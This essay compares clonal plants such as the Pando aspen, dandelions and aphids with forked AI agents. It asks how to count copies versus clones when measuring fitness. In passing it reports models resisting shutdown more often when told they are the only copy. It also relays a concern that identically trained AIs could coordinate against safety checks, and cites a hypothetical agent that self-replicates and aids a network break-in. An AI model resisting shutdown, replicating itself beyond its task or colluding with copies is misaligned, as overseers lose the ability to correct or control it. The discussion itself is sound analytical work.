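# Genets and ramets among AI agents: counting fitness per copy or per clone

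## Plants with many stems and agents with many copies

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) in the Fishlake National Forest in central Utah. It has about 47,000 stems, each of which looks like an ordinary tree with its own trunk and crown. The stems grow from one root system, which spreads outward and sends up new shoots. According to the US Forest Service's *Pando* page, the stand came from a single seed, covers 106 acres and weighs nearly 13 million pounds, which would make it the largest organism anyone has found. Researchers first identified it in the 1970s by the trees' appearance. In *“Pando” Lives*, DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008) tested the stems' DNA and found a single genetic entity where the earlier work had placed it, with 40 other genotypes growing next to it.

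The number of individuals depends on whether one counts trunks, which gives 47,000, or germinated seeds, which gives one. People who choose differently can still agree on every fact about the roots, genes and trunks. Botanists have argued over this choice for more than two centuries, and it affects how they describe plant evolution, including whether they say that 47,000 plants or just one has done well in that part of Utah.

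AI agents raise a similar problem. A user can copy an agent built on a language model (a program trained to produce text), along with what the agent has stored from earlier work. If one agent becomes a hundred, the result could count as a hundred individuals or as one individual with a hundred parts. Anyone applying evolutionary reasoning to such agents has to choose between these counts, because natural selection depends on some individuals leaving more successors than others.

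### Genets and ramets

The terms "genet" and "ramet" come from the British plant ecologist John Harper. *The Demography of Plants* (Harper and White, 1974), which used them early on, describes plants whose parts take root and may eventually break away, so that one genet comes to consist of many separate ramets. *Plant individuality* (2012), by the philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke, gives the definitions from Harper's 1977 textbook. A *genet* is all the living material descended, without further sex, from one fertilised egg. A *ramet* is one physically coherent plant within a genet, able in principle to live by itself. Clarke points out that mutation soon makes the parts of a genet differ genetically, but they still belong to it because membership depends only on descent.

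Pando is one genet of about 47,000 ramets. Some of the present trees are over 130 years old, but the genet is far older than any of them and probably dates back at least to the end of the last ice age. According to Utah State University's *Genetic Issues and Pando* page, no tissue from the original seedling is likely to have survived.

Aspen ramets can live alone, unlike a branch cut from an oak. Some of the roots connecting them rot, and burrowing animals or subsiding ground sever others. Clarke reports in *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory* that this usually doesn't harm the isolated trees, although younger ones may depend more on the root network.

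Strawberry plants separate more completely. The plant puts out a runner, a thin stem along the ground, and a new plant with its own roots grows from it. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) notes that the runner breaks easily, after which nothing physical joins the two plants. They still belong to one genet because the new plant did not grow from a fertilised egg. Growers also create separate ramets of one genet deliberately. According to Godfrey-Smith, every Red Delicious apple tree in the world is a ramet derived from one tree that lived in Iowa.

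Dandelions are harder to classify because many of them set seed without fertilisation, a process botanists call apomixis. The seed blows away and germinates in another field, as ordinary offspring would, but it has its mother's genotype and so belongs to her genet. Aphids do something similar: females bear young without mating for several generations, and then a sexual generation follows. Each aphid has its own body and so counts as a ramet, if the term can apply to animals, and a single genet may be feeding on many plants at once. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that for evolutionary purposes the scattered dandelion or aphid clone is the individual.

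Counting only ramets can make plots look alike when they hold different numbers of genets. Harper and White describe an experiment with perennial ryegrass, whose ramets are leafy side shoots. The experimenters sowed plots at densities that differed thirtyfold. Twenty weeks later the plots had converged on the same density of shoots but still held different numbers of genets. They converged partly because whole genets died and partly because the survivors carried more or fewer shoots.

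The same review gives duckweed as an example of something that can be seen as either a population or a single plant. Duckweed floats on ponds as small fronds, and each frond buds off daughters that drift free. A beaker of it fills up along the standard curve for a growing population, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off as the lowest fronds die for lack of light. Harper and White also treat the beaker as a model of "a single plant that happens to fall to pieces when it is growing".

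### What a fork copies

In "The Pando Problem" (2025), the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares the individuality of AI systems with that of an aspen clone. When people talk about an AI scheming or protecting its goals, they assume that some definite thing is doing the scheming. This assumption works for a person, whose body, mind and ambitions go together. In a language model, the trained network and the character it presents can be separated, and Kulveit thinks individuality in such systems is often closer to that of plants than to that of people. He worries about safety methods that set AIs against one another as if they were separate players, because systems with the same training might predict each other well enough to act together without communicating.

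Kulveit offers this analogy to improve intuitions, and it concerns selfhood and coordination more than fitness. An answer about selfhood or coordination may not hold for fitness, because a copy of an agent might always act as part of a larger whole and still crowd out the other copies, much as a vigorous aspen stem may shade a weaker one on the same roots. Studying fitness requires looking at what copying an agent involves.

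An agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results before taking its next step. Its behavior at a given moment depends on its weights, instructions, context and persistent memory. The *weights* are the model's trained numerical parameters. Ordinary use does not change them, and many agents can use the same set at once. The *instructions* are text from a developer or user about how to behave and what to do. The *context* is everything the model has to work from in the current session, including earlier messages, the commands it has run and their results. *Persistent memory* consists of notes, files or records that the agent reads and writes and that remain after a session ends.

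Without persistent memory, an agent would begin each session with only its training and its instructions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with an empty context. According to Anthropic's documentation, two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the model writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. The software loads both into the context when a conversation starts, as text that the model takes into account but is not forced to follow. This kind of memory changes an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, so two agents with identical weights can act quite differently if their notes differ.

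To *fork* an agent is to start a second agent from its weights and memory and then run the two separately. Each separately running agent is a *copy*, which is analogous to a ramet. All the copies descended from one founding event make up a *clone*, which is analogous to a genet.

Anthropic's documentation for its toolkit for building agents illustrates forking with a programmer whose agent has already analysed an application's login code. The programmer wants to try a second design without losing the first.

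1. Before the fork there is one session, with an identifier and a saved history of everything the agent has read, done and concluded.
2. On the fork command the software creates a new session with an identifier of its own and copies the history into it. The original session keeps its history and identifier unchanged.
3. The weights stay as they were. Both sessions call on the same model.
4. The working files stay as they were too, and this can catch people out. The software duplicates the conversation and leaves the file system alone, so if the forked agent edits a file, every other session working in that directory meets the edited version.
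5. The programmer can now continue either session independently of the other.

The two copies' histories are identical at first but seldom stay so for long. Programmers usually fork an agent to give the copies different requests. Even copies given the same request tend to diverge, because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text partly at random, and because the same command may return different results at different times. Whatever a copy writes or reads then joins its context and influences what it does next.

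A new aspen shoot inherits the genome of the older stems but not their height or scars, and it has to grow its own trunk. A forked agent, by contrast, starts with the whole recorded past of the original, including whatever the original learned an hour earlier.

Forking and persistent memory are ordinary features of commercial tools. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a fork command that copies a conversation's full history into a new thread with a new identifier, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify. OpenAI's *Memories* page describes an optional feature that carries preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls from earlier threads into later work. A proposal from the Agent Client Protocol (2025), a project to standardise how coding tools and agents communicate, would give different agents a common way to fork a session. Its design is modelled on Anthropic's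 toolkit and also treats a fork as a new session with its own identifier. These documents show that the features exist, but not how often people use them or whether forked copies compete with one another.

### Three arrangements of memory

Agents that run on the same weights can still differ a lot in how much else they share. Suppose an agent working on software discovers that the tests fail unless the database is already running, and writes this down. Its operator now wants ten agents to work on the software.

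The operator might start ten new copies from the same weights without the notes. Each would then have to discover the database independently. Copies that share *weights only* have no more in common than the agents of two strangers who use the same model.

With *duplicated memory*, each of the ten copies gets its own duplicate of the notes, so all of them know about the database from the start. After that, the notes are separate. If the third copy records something new, only that copy and any agents later forked from it will have the record. A forked conversation history works this way.

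The ten might instead keep reading from and writing to one *common store*. The other nine can then read what the third copy records on Monday. Claude Code's automatic notes work this way within a project. Anthropic says they cover one repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), including any parallel working directories attached to it. Every session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of a conversation, so a copy that is already running may lack the newest notes for a while and differ from copies that have them.

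A fork can copy some of an agent's memory and leave the rest shared. When two Claude Code sessions fork within the same project, each has its own copy of the conversation history, and these copies diverge, but both sessions use the same notes on disk. Calling such agents "copies with the same memory" omits the detail that matters most for evolution, which is whether a change in one also reaches the other.

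Plants match these arrangements only in part. Red Delicious trees on different continents are fairly similar to copies that share only weights, since the trees have the same genotype and no ongoing connection. A common store is somewhat like Pando's roots, but roots carry water and nutrients, which one stem can gain at another's expense, while a note is as useful to the first reader after nine others have read it. Duplicated memory has no good match among plants, since even a strawberry runner does not transfer a record of what happened to the old plant into the new one.

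### Fitness and the choice of what to count

A unit's *fitness* is its expected contribution, through survival and reproduction, to the next count of such units. Biologists differ on what to count. Some count offspring, while others count grand-offspring so that sickly young don't add to fitness. Some mean the number a type would leave on average, and others mean the number it did leave. Clarke (2010) reviews these definitions in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* and concludes that they all amount to representation in future generations of individuals. To measure fitness, even the fitness of a gene or a trait, biologists therefore have to count individuals.

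In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ (*variation*), offspring resemble their parents in the respects in which members differ (*inheritance*), and some variants leave more offspring than others (*differences in reproduction*). In Clarke's example, if childhood illness kills small members of a population more often than large ones, and size is heritable, average size will go up. The three conditions are stated without reference to genes, or even life, so one can ask whether software agents meet them. But checking any of the conditions requires first deciding what the members of the population are.

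Variation within a population depends on whether its members are stems or genets. If they are stems, Pando is a population of 47,000, and a botanist can look for differences among them. If we count genets instead, Pando is a single member of a population that also includes its small neighbours and the other aspen clones of the region. A tall stem and a short one in Pando are then like a long and a short branch on one tree.

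Identifying inheritance requires deciding which individual is the parent of which. Godfrey-Smith puts this difficulty at the centre of the botanical dispute, since new living material may be a new individual or growth of an old one. If a shoot that comes up from aspen roots counts as the offspring of an older stem, the resemblance between parent and offspring is nearly complete. If it counts as growth, the offspring are seedlings, which resemble their parent less because about half their genes come from another tree. The contrast is greater for agents with duplicated memory, because a fork passes on learned notes as faithfully as everything else.

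In an invented example, two genets in a meadow reproduce differently over ten years. Genet A spreads by runners but produces no new plants from seed. Genet B hardly spreads, but three of its seeds grow into new plants.

| | Genet A | Genet B |
|---|---|---|
| Ramets at the start | 100 | 10 |
| Ramets after ten years | 300 | 13, including three seedlings |
| Genets after ten years | 1 | 4, including three seedlings |
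| Contribution per original ramet | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Contribution per original genet | 1 | 4 |

If these outcomes are typical of the two types, A is fitter by ramet count and B by genet count. Both counts are correct, so two botanists with the same data can disagree about which type's traits will spread if one counts ramets and the other counts genets.

Clarke argues convincingly that counting genes instead of plants does not avoid the choice. A cow that eats a lot of grass gains cells, each with another set of the cow's genes, yet no geneticist would say that the genes had become fitter. Geneticists count the gene copies that get into a new generation, so they must first decide what a generation is. An aspen that founds a grove of thousands of trees may have only grown, like the cow, or it may have produced thousands of new organisms, and we cannot tell which by counting genes.

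The same ambiguity affects agents when someone forks them unequally. Suppose an operator has two agents with different notes, forks the first until fifty copies are running, and leaves the second as it is. If we count copies, the first agent has fifty and the second has one. If we count clones, there are still two, and one has grown. A clone that only grows produces no new clones, however many copies it contains. Whether it can also reproduce depends on what counts as the start of a new clone, which in agents is not marked by a fertilised egg as it is in plants.

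## Deciding which copies belong to one clone

Botanists date a genet from a fertilised egg because fertilisation combines genes from two parents into a new genotype. A runner or root shoot only copies that genotype.

Sorting copies of agents into clones requires choosing a founding event other than fertilisation. The obvious candidates are the release of a set of weights, the creation of an agent with its own memory, and each fork. The choice rests on analogy, and no experiment on software could show that one of these is the true counterpart of fertilisation. Some are still more useful than others. A founding event should introduce something that later copies inherit, and it should happen less often than copying, or there will be nothing to group.

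### Three candidates for a founding event

Suppose a clone begins when a developer releases a set of weights. Training has produced parameters that no earlier model had, and they are identical in every agent that runs on them. The clone then includes all the agents that use the model, even those of customers who don't know of each other. This is a sensible unit for asking whether one model is displacing another. It is too coarse for asking whether an agent with good notes is multiplying faster than one with bad notes, because both belong to the same clone.

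Suppose instead that a clone begins when someone creates an agent with a new memory of its own. The agent's forks inherit whatever it records. An operator who starts ten agents with ten empty memories founds ten clones. Giving ten copies the notes of one agent, or connecting them to a common store, only enlarges an existing clone.

*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes software that makes a new personal agent from an existing one. The software copies the parent's code, prompts and skills into a new repository, but not its memories. It gives the new agent a name and a mission, then runs the tests that came with the parent's code. If the tests pass, it saves a "birth commit", a version of the files with a permanent identifier, and records which version of the parent they came from. Zhao and Zhao's own agents form a line of four, named Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch. If founding memories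 define clones, these are four clones, and Lucy is Adam's parent roughly as an aspen is the parent of a seedling. Someone more interested in inherited code could put all four in one clone.

As long as agents keep the weights they started with, clones defined by founding memory are nested within clones defined by weights. One weights clone may contain thousands of memory clones. An observer can use both levels, for instance to compare models by weights and agents by founding memory, but has to say which level each count uses.

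If each fork counts as a founding event, every clone contains only one copy, so "clone" and "copy" mean the same thing. When someone forks an agent three times, the original stays in its existing clone and each new copy founds its own, as does any copy later forked from those. A botanist would get the same result by treating every strawberry runner as a seed. There may be good reasons to count copies, but they don't require treating forks as founding events, since one can count copies and still record which clone each belongs to.

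*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks which is the original if someone makes two copies of an agent. Clone membership doesn't depend on the answer, because both copies descend from the same founding event.

Memories can also merge, which the tissues of two genets do not normally do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents. Several agents can adopt one "persona", a set of files holding instructions, a personality and long-term memories. Each agent edits its own copy of the files and can bring in newer versions of the shared ones. A human can also add one agent's improvements to the shared files, where the other agents can get them. An agent may then have notes from several others, so its ancestry looks more like a network than a tree.

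Merging two separately founded memories would produce a combination that neither source had, which is closer to fertilisation than any of the three candidates is. A genet includes only what descends from the egg without further sex, so the analogy suggests that such a merger should start a new clone.

### How botanists assign stems to genets

The most direct way to tell whether two stems belong to one genet is to dig up whatever connects them, but this often fails because the connections rot. In *Genet assignment and population structure analysis in a clonal forest-floor herb*, Tsujimoto, Araki and colleagues (2019) studied *Cardamine leucantha*, an East Asian woodland plant that spreads by long underground stems. The link between a mother plant and its daughter lasts only one or two years. The largest genet they found stretched at least 20 metres, and digging would have revealed only its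 most recent connections.

Botanists therefore compare genetic markers, which are places in the genome where members of a species often differ. They measure the genetic distance between every pair of stems and group the stems that are genetically close. Mutation and laboratory error both produce small differences within a genet, so botanists have to set a threshold for how much difference to allow. A threshold that is too loose groups a plant with its own seedlings, while one that is too strict splits a genet into several.

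Tsujimoto and colleagues first tried their method on plants whose relationships they knew. Pairs from the same genet had distances of 0 to 4, while pairs from different genets had distances of at least 15, even when they were half-siblings. A threshold of 14 gave the correct number of genets, 15. They then sampled 372 plants from a plot 20 metres square in Hokkaido and read 363 markers in each. Again most distances were either small or large, and a threshold in the gap gave 61 genets. Two other computer programs gave 67 and 68.

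In this procedure, a plant joins a genet if it is close enough to at least one member. Two plants in the same genet can therefore differ by more than the threshold if a chain of other plants connects them. The threshold in the Hokkaido plot was 43, but some pairs in the largest genet had distances as high as 63.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the number of genets counted. Michel, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Long‐term demography and spatial genetic structure*, sampled 369 stems of sassafras, a small tree that sends up shoots from its roots, in one hectare of forest in Tennessee. They counted 174 genets at the strictest threshold and 17 at the loosest one they tried. They had confirmed in the field that two of the stems were connected, so they chose the first threshold that put those two in one genet. This gave 31 genets.

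One connected pair is weak evidence for the chosen threshold. It rules out thresholds strict enough to separate the two stems, but it can't show that a looser one would be wrong. Leaf shape gives the chosen threshold some further support, since ten stems with unusual five-lobed leaves all fell into one genet, and two with four-lobed leaves fell into another.

To describe how clonal a population is, botanists often use an index of clonal richness:

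R = (G − 1)/(N − 1)

Here *G* is the number of genets found and *N* is the number of ramets sampled. *R* is 0 if all the ramets belong to one genet and 1 if each belongs to a different one. For the sassafras, *R* was 0.470 at the strictest threshold, 0.082 at the chosen one and 0.043 at the loosest.

R also depends on how many stems researchers sample. *New insights into the population genetics of partially clonal organisms* (Arnaud-Haond, Stoeckel and Bailleul, 2019), which re-examines data from 165 seagrass meadows, warns that R falls as researchers add samples. Once they have found the large genets, many of the stems they add belong to those genets, so N rises faster than G. A meadow can therefore look more clonal merely because researchers sampled more of its stems.

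Loxdale and Lushai (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, argue that what biologists identify as a clone depends partly on the number and type of markers they examine. Two aphids that match at ten markers may differ at an eleventh. If researchers read enough of the genome, they might find that every member of a supposed clone is genetically unique.

Loxdale and Lushai point out that biologists use "clone" to mean either an asexual lineage descended from a single mother or, more strictly, such a lineage whose members are also genetically identical. Mutation is a serious problem for the stricter sense, since a clone defined that way might have only one member. It is much less of a problem for the sense based on descent, because a mutated stem still grew from the same egg. The software package *RClone* uses the sense based on descent, grouping slightly different genotypes into one lineage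 if they appear to come from the same act of sexual reproduction.

In the Hokkaido plants, examining more markers produced fewer genets. An earlier study of the plot used eight microsatellites (short repeated stretches of DNA) and found 137 genets. Tsujimoto and colleagues used 13 and found between 94 and 127, depending on the threshold and the program. This doesn't contradict Loxdale and Lushai, because these counts allowed for some differences within a genet. Reading more of the genome makes two stems less likely to count as identical, but it also makes it easier to tell whether they share an ancestor. With 363 markers of another kind, the gap between close and distant pairs was clearer, which made it easier to set the threshold.

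### Counting a thousand copies

Imagine 1,000 running copies that all use one set of weights. Their operator originally created four agents, each with its own memory, and produced the rest by forking. Every copy has the memory of one of those four, along with whatever it has added since. The number of clones depends on the founding event:

| Founding event | Clones (G) | Copies (N) | Clonal richness (R) |
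|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Creation of an agent with its own memory | 4 | 1,000 | 3/999, or about 0.003 |
| Each fork | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

R covers its whole possible range here even though the agents don't change. The sassafras counts varied because Michel and colleagues were trying to estimate a definite number, the number of seeds that gave rise to the 369 stems. The operator of the 1,000 copies may know every copy's complete history and still have to decide whether to report 1, 4 or 1,000 clones.

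The sampling problem also applies to agents. Suppose four founding memories have 250 descendants each. An auditor who examines ten copies chosen at random has nearly a four-in-five chance of finding all four memories, in which case R is 3/9, or about 0.33. That is more than a hundred times the R for the full population. Anyone who reports R for a group of agents should also give G and N.

### Evidence of descent among agents

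A complete log of forks would be better evidence than the physical connections a botanist can dig up, because the record of a connection survives after the copies separate. In L3M, a ledger lists every agent and its parent, and the software can add entries but not rewrite old ones. Each agent also has a log of its messages, actions and results. A new agent can fork from any point in that log and inherits the transcript up to that point. The ledger keeps its entries after an operator retires an agent, so an investigator can trace ancestry through agents that no longer run. With records like these, an investigator could trace each of the 1,000 copies back to one of the four founding memories without a threshold.

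But a log covers only copying done through the software, so it may miss an agent whose files someone copied to another computer by hand. Records can also start too late or be unreliable. Zhao and Zhao's line from Lucy to Enoch is older than their format for recording births, and they acknowledge that someone could alter their lineage records without leaving a sign. When the log is missing, an investigator has to infer descent from resemblance, as botanists do.

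The simplest way to compare weights is by hash, a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly change the code, so two agents whose weights have the same hash are running on identical weights. This is like a marker test that allows no differences. It identifies the weights clone but can't separate copies with different memories, since all 1,000 copies in the example have the same hash. It also fails to match a model with its descendants after *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) or *quantising* (storing the parameters with less precision).

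Researchers have detected descent in such cases by comparing models' weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the internal structure of two models' weights. In its benchmark tests, pairs related by descent always scored higher than unrelated pairs, even after fine-tuning or quantising. The method also distinguished descendants from models that had only learned to imitate another model's outputs. On ten public models, it correctly classified three as related and seven as unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used a different comparison of weights to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2-70B.

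Outsiders often can't inspect a model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a test that needs only the model's outputs. The tester gives many varied prompts to the model and its suspected parent, and checks whether their answers match more often than the model's answers match those of unrelated models. The comparison with unrelated models is needed to measure how often answers match by chance.

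These experiments give good evidence that researchers can recover the ancestry of weights. They don't determine when a descendant has changed enough to count as a new clone. If a clone begins with the release of new weights, a fine-tuned model starts a new clone with a known parent, even though a statistical test would show that the two models are related.

The ancestry of memories is harder to recover. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes a memory system that links each record to the records from which the agent produced it. In the paper's example, a user named Alice gives her agent a new door code on Monday. The agent writes a summary of the day, then uses it on Tuesday to write a weekly profile. The links lead from the profile through the summary to Alice's message. The system is meant for deletion, because removing the door code completely requires finding everything the agent derived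 from it. It would also help to identify clones, because each record has a random tag, and memories that began separately would seldom share a tag unless someone had copied a record from one to the other.

Most agents probably lack anything so convenient. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that research on the origins of stored memories deals mostly with static logs, and that little work addresses how to preserve lineage when an agent condenses its notes, which is when the links tend to disappear. An investigator would then have to compare the text of the memory files, and could make both of the botanists' mistakes. Two unrelated agents working on the same software may look related because each has noted that the tests need a running database. Two copies from one clone may rewrite their notes until hardly a sentence matches. A company that sets up all its agents from one template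 makes clones harder to tell apart, much as a plant does by dropping its seeds close by. An operator could reduce these errors by forking some copies under observation and using them to set a similarity threshold, as Tsujimoto and colleagues did with plants of known parentage.

Updating the weights creates a different problem. Suppose the operator moves 400 of the 1,000 copies to a newer model and lets them keep their memories. There are then two clones by weights but still four by founding memory. If the 400 include some but not all of the copies from each memory clone, every memory clone is split between two sets of weights, and the clones are no longer nested. If the operator updates all 1,000 at once, a count by weights records one clone going extinct and another appearing, although every agent keeps its notes and continues its work.

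Plants offer no real precedent for replacing an agent's model, since a living aspen stem can't exchange its whole genome for another. Zhao and Zhao avoid the problem by treating the model as a replaceable service and basing an agent's identity on its code and other versioned files, which keeps the line of descent intact through an update. But they did not measure whether an agent behaves the same way after the change, so little of what mattered in the old agent may survive.

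### Counting agents for legal purposes

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way of counting that does not depend on descent. Its authors are legal scholars and philosophers concerned with who is responsible when AI agents cause harm. In their opening story, a user accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of these systems breaks into a defence contractor's network. The authors ask how many AI actors were involved.

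Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because the people who deploy an agent often can't foresee or monitor everything it does, and penalties aimed at the agent might still influence it. A penalty can deter an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goals.

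To find these units, they look for "coherent bundles of beliefs and desires", meaning sets of beliefs and goals that work together to produce action. They borrow the idea from theories of personal identity going back to John Locke, but they don't require an AI to be conscious. The system only has to behave as though it is pursuing goals. Seventeen copies might form one agent or seventeen, depending on how their goals fit together.

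Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

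The twins also show why this count can differ from one made to study evolution. Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg, so by the botanical definition they form one genet in both versions of the story, and only their goals change. Two copies of an AI agent could likewise belong to one clone but have opposed goals, in which case Arbel and colleagues would count two agents. Agents built on models from different companies could share a goal so completely that Arbel and colleagues would count them as one, even though they had no common founding event.

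Even copies with identical instructions may not share a goal. A copy might want the user to get help from anyone, or it might want to be the one that helps. In the second case, another copy's success doesn't achieve its goal, so the two are separate agents. Arbel and colleagues cite a finding by the research group Palisade that models already inclined to resist shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence that models care about their copies, because the same message warned them that they would never run again. Goals are also hard to observe, as Arbel and colleagues admit, because two systems can behave alike while pursuing different ends.

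Even within botany, the right count depends on the question. Douhovnikoff and Leventhal (2016), in *The use of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium in clonal plant systems*, modelled an imaginary population of 1,000 stems in which one clone gradually replaces the others. They tracked a standard measure of genetic diversity at one gene, of which the clone carried two identical versions. When only 38 genotypes remained, diversity had fallen from 0.50 to 0.04 counting every stem, but was still 0.50 counting each genotype once. They recommend counting genotypes to study a population's founders and counting stems to predict the genes of the next generation. Because published studies do both, they advise researchers to report both results.

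People may also count AI systems for purposes other than measuring fitness. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers how many digital minds might come to exist, and notes that copying and forking make distinct individuals hard to count. It discusses one alternative, estimating total computation, which avoids the question of individuality. That total would be of little use for measuring fitness, because it doesn't show which agent descends from which.

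Arbel and colleagues' proposed solution also involves a kind of selection. They want the law to create "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. An AI managing an A-corp would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money and disappear. But a list of the surviving companies would not show which clones had multiplied, because one company might employ copies from several clones, and copies from a single clone might work for several competitors.

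## The argument for counting the whole clone

Once stems or agents have been sorted into clones, the question remains whether to measure fitness by clone or by member. Daniel Janzen argued for measuring it by clone in his four-page 1977 paper "What are dandelions and aphids?", which counts both organisms in an unfamiliar way.

### Dandelions and aphids in pieces

Janzen treats everything that grows from one fertilised dandelion egg as a single long-lived plant, which he calls the "evolutionary individual". At any moment, some of its parts are drifting (seeds), some are growing (young plants), some are dividing into new parts (plants in flower) and some are dying. The parts of an ordinary tree also grow, divide and die, but they don't drift. In the passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, Janzen describes the dandelion as a very large tree with "no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

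Janzen thinks natural selection could have kept the parts in contact, but that scattering suits the resources dandelions live on. A trunk is worth growing in a forest, where it lifts leaves above the neighbours' leaves. On a roadside, where bare soil opens in different spots from year to year, a plant gains more from loose parts that can land in each gap.

He also counts a clone of aphids as one scattered insect. If new leaves let the clone grow from forty aphids to four thousand, one individual has eaten well and grown, and the number of individuals hasn't changed. A ladybird that eats fifty of the aphids has eaten part of that individual, as a caterpillar eats part of an oak. The individual dies only when its last aphid dies.

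On this view, an agent grows when it forks. If computing becomes cheap and an operator's ten copies become ten thousand, they are still one agent, now larger. Deleting a copy removes part of that agent. The copy's recent notes are lost too if it had its own duplicate of the memory, but anything it wrote to a shared store remains available to the other copies.

So far this only redescribes the facts consistently. An ecologist who counts four thousand aphids can accept all of those facts and still need a reason to prefer Janzen's number.

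### From oak to aspen to violet

Godfrey-Smith sets out one such reason as a series of small steps, although he doesn't accept the conclusion. Everyone counts an oak as one individual, however many branches it has. An aspen grove also has many upright parts, but they are joined underground. Whether the connection is visible shouldn't affect how many individuals there are, so the grove is one individual too. A violet spreads by runners, producing new parts by the same kind of growth as the aspen, and it would be odd if breaking a runner increased the number of violets. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin concluded in 2004 that anyone who calls a tree an individual must say the same of all the ramets of a violet taken together. Janzen's dandelion example extends the argument to parts that were never connected by a runner.

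Each step is hard to resist, but the argument can also run in reverse. One could start with violets growing in separate pots, call them separate plants, and work back to conclude that an oak is a colony of branches. Botanists once believed this. Clarke quotes Richard Bradley, who wrote in 1721 that twigs and branches are "so many plants growing one upon the other". The series gives a good reason to treat oaks, aspens and violets alike, but a much weaker reason to count each clone as one plant, as we do an oak.

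A similar series of cases exists for agents. One agent may work in several sessions at once that read and write the same notes, and few people would call the sessions different agents. If the operator gives each session its own copy of the notes, the sessions can no longer share discoveries, but each still continues from the same past. Someone who thinks that breaking a runner doesn't change the number of violets should also think that separating the notes doesn't change the number of agents. The argument doesn't extend to copies that share only weights, at least if a new memory starts a new clone, because those copies have no remembered past in common. Like the botanical version, this argument by analogy can be reversed. Someone who thinks the sessions with separate notes are different agents can conclude that the sessions sharing notes were different agents too.

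### Counting growth without counting births

John Harper devised a way to study genets by counting ramets. Clarke describes the procedure. A demographer marks off a piece of ground, returns at regular intervals and records which plants have appeared and which have died, noting whether each new one came from a seed or grew from an existing plant. The size of a genet then follows from

g(t+1) = g(t) + B − D

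where *g(t)* is the number of parts the genet has at one visit, *B* is the number of parts it gains before the next visit and *D* is the number it loses. The parts may be ramets, shoots, leaves or anything else that is easy to count.

The same calculation applies to a clone of agents. If a clone starts the month with 20 copies, and its operator forks 12 more and deletes 5, it ends with 27. Someone who counts copies would record 12 births and 5 deaths. On Janzen's view, one individual grew by about a third, without any births or deaths.

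Harper's equation measures the size of a genet. On the genet view, however, a genet's fitness depends on how many new genets it founds. Demographers use size as a stand-in because counting a plant's successful seeds over its lifetime is nearly impossible, and because a genet's seed output equals its number of ramets multiplied by the average output of each. Clarke compares growth on this view to healthy heart cells, which help a person have children but are not themselves offspring.

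The stand-in works only while the parts remain fertile. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, estimated the ages of aspen clones from their DNA and found that male sexual fitness declined significantly as clones aged. A large old clone may therefore produce fewer new genets than we would expect from its number of stems.

The link between a clone's size and the number of new clones it founds could be even weaker for agents. Suppose that a new clone begins whenever someone creates an agent with its own memory, and that each existing copy has a 1-in-50 chance per month of being used as the model for one. A clone of 27 copies would then found about 0.54 new clones a month on average, and a clone twice as large would found twice as many. But an operator might instead keep one master copy and set up every new agent from it. The other 26 copies would then add nothing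 to the clone's chance of founding another, and Harper's equation would still describe the clone's size correctly but be useless as a guide to its fitness.

### Spreading the risk

Growth can also help a genet survive. The botanist Robert Cook suggested that clonal plants benefit from having their parts spread out, because the genet survives as long as one part does, and a single accident is unlikely to reach them all. How much a clone benefits depends on whether accidents strike its parts independently.

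Take a clone of 20 agents in which each copy has a 0.1 chance of loss in any month, perhaps because a disk fails or a user closes an account. If these losses are independent, the chance of losing all 20 in the same month is 0.1 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 10^-20, which is small enough to ignore. Now add one cause that would remove every copy together, such as the withdrawal of the weights by the company that hosts them, and give it a probability of 0.01 a month. The clone's total risk is

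0.01 + (0.99 × 10^-20) ≈ 0.01

The shared cause accounts for almost all of it. The table repeats the calculation for smaller clones and extends it to a year, assuming the operator replaces lost copies at the start of each month.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy independently in a month | Chance that the clone ends in a month, including the shared cause | Chance that the clone lasts a year |
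|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 88% |
| 20 | 10^-20 | 0.01 | 89% |

Almost all the protection comes from the second and third copies. More copies cannot raise the clone's chance of lasting a year above 89%. To do better, the operator would have to reduce the risk the copies share, for example by using weights they can store on their own machines.

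The calculation also gives the best practical reason for keeping track of clones. A single copy in the clone of 20 has a life expectancy of about nine months, while the clone's is about a hundred months. The life expectancy of a copy therefore understates how long a set of learned notes will go on influencing what agents do.

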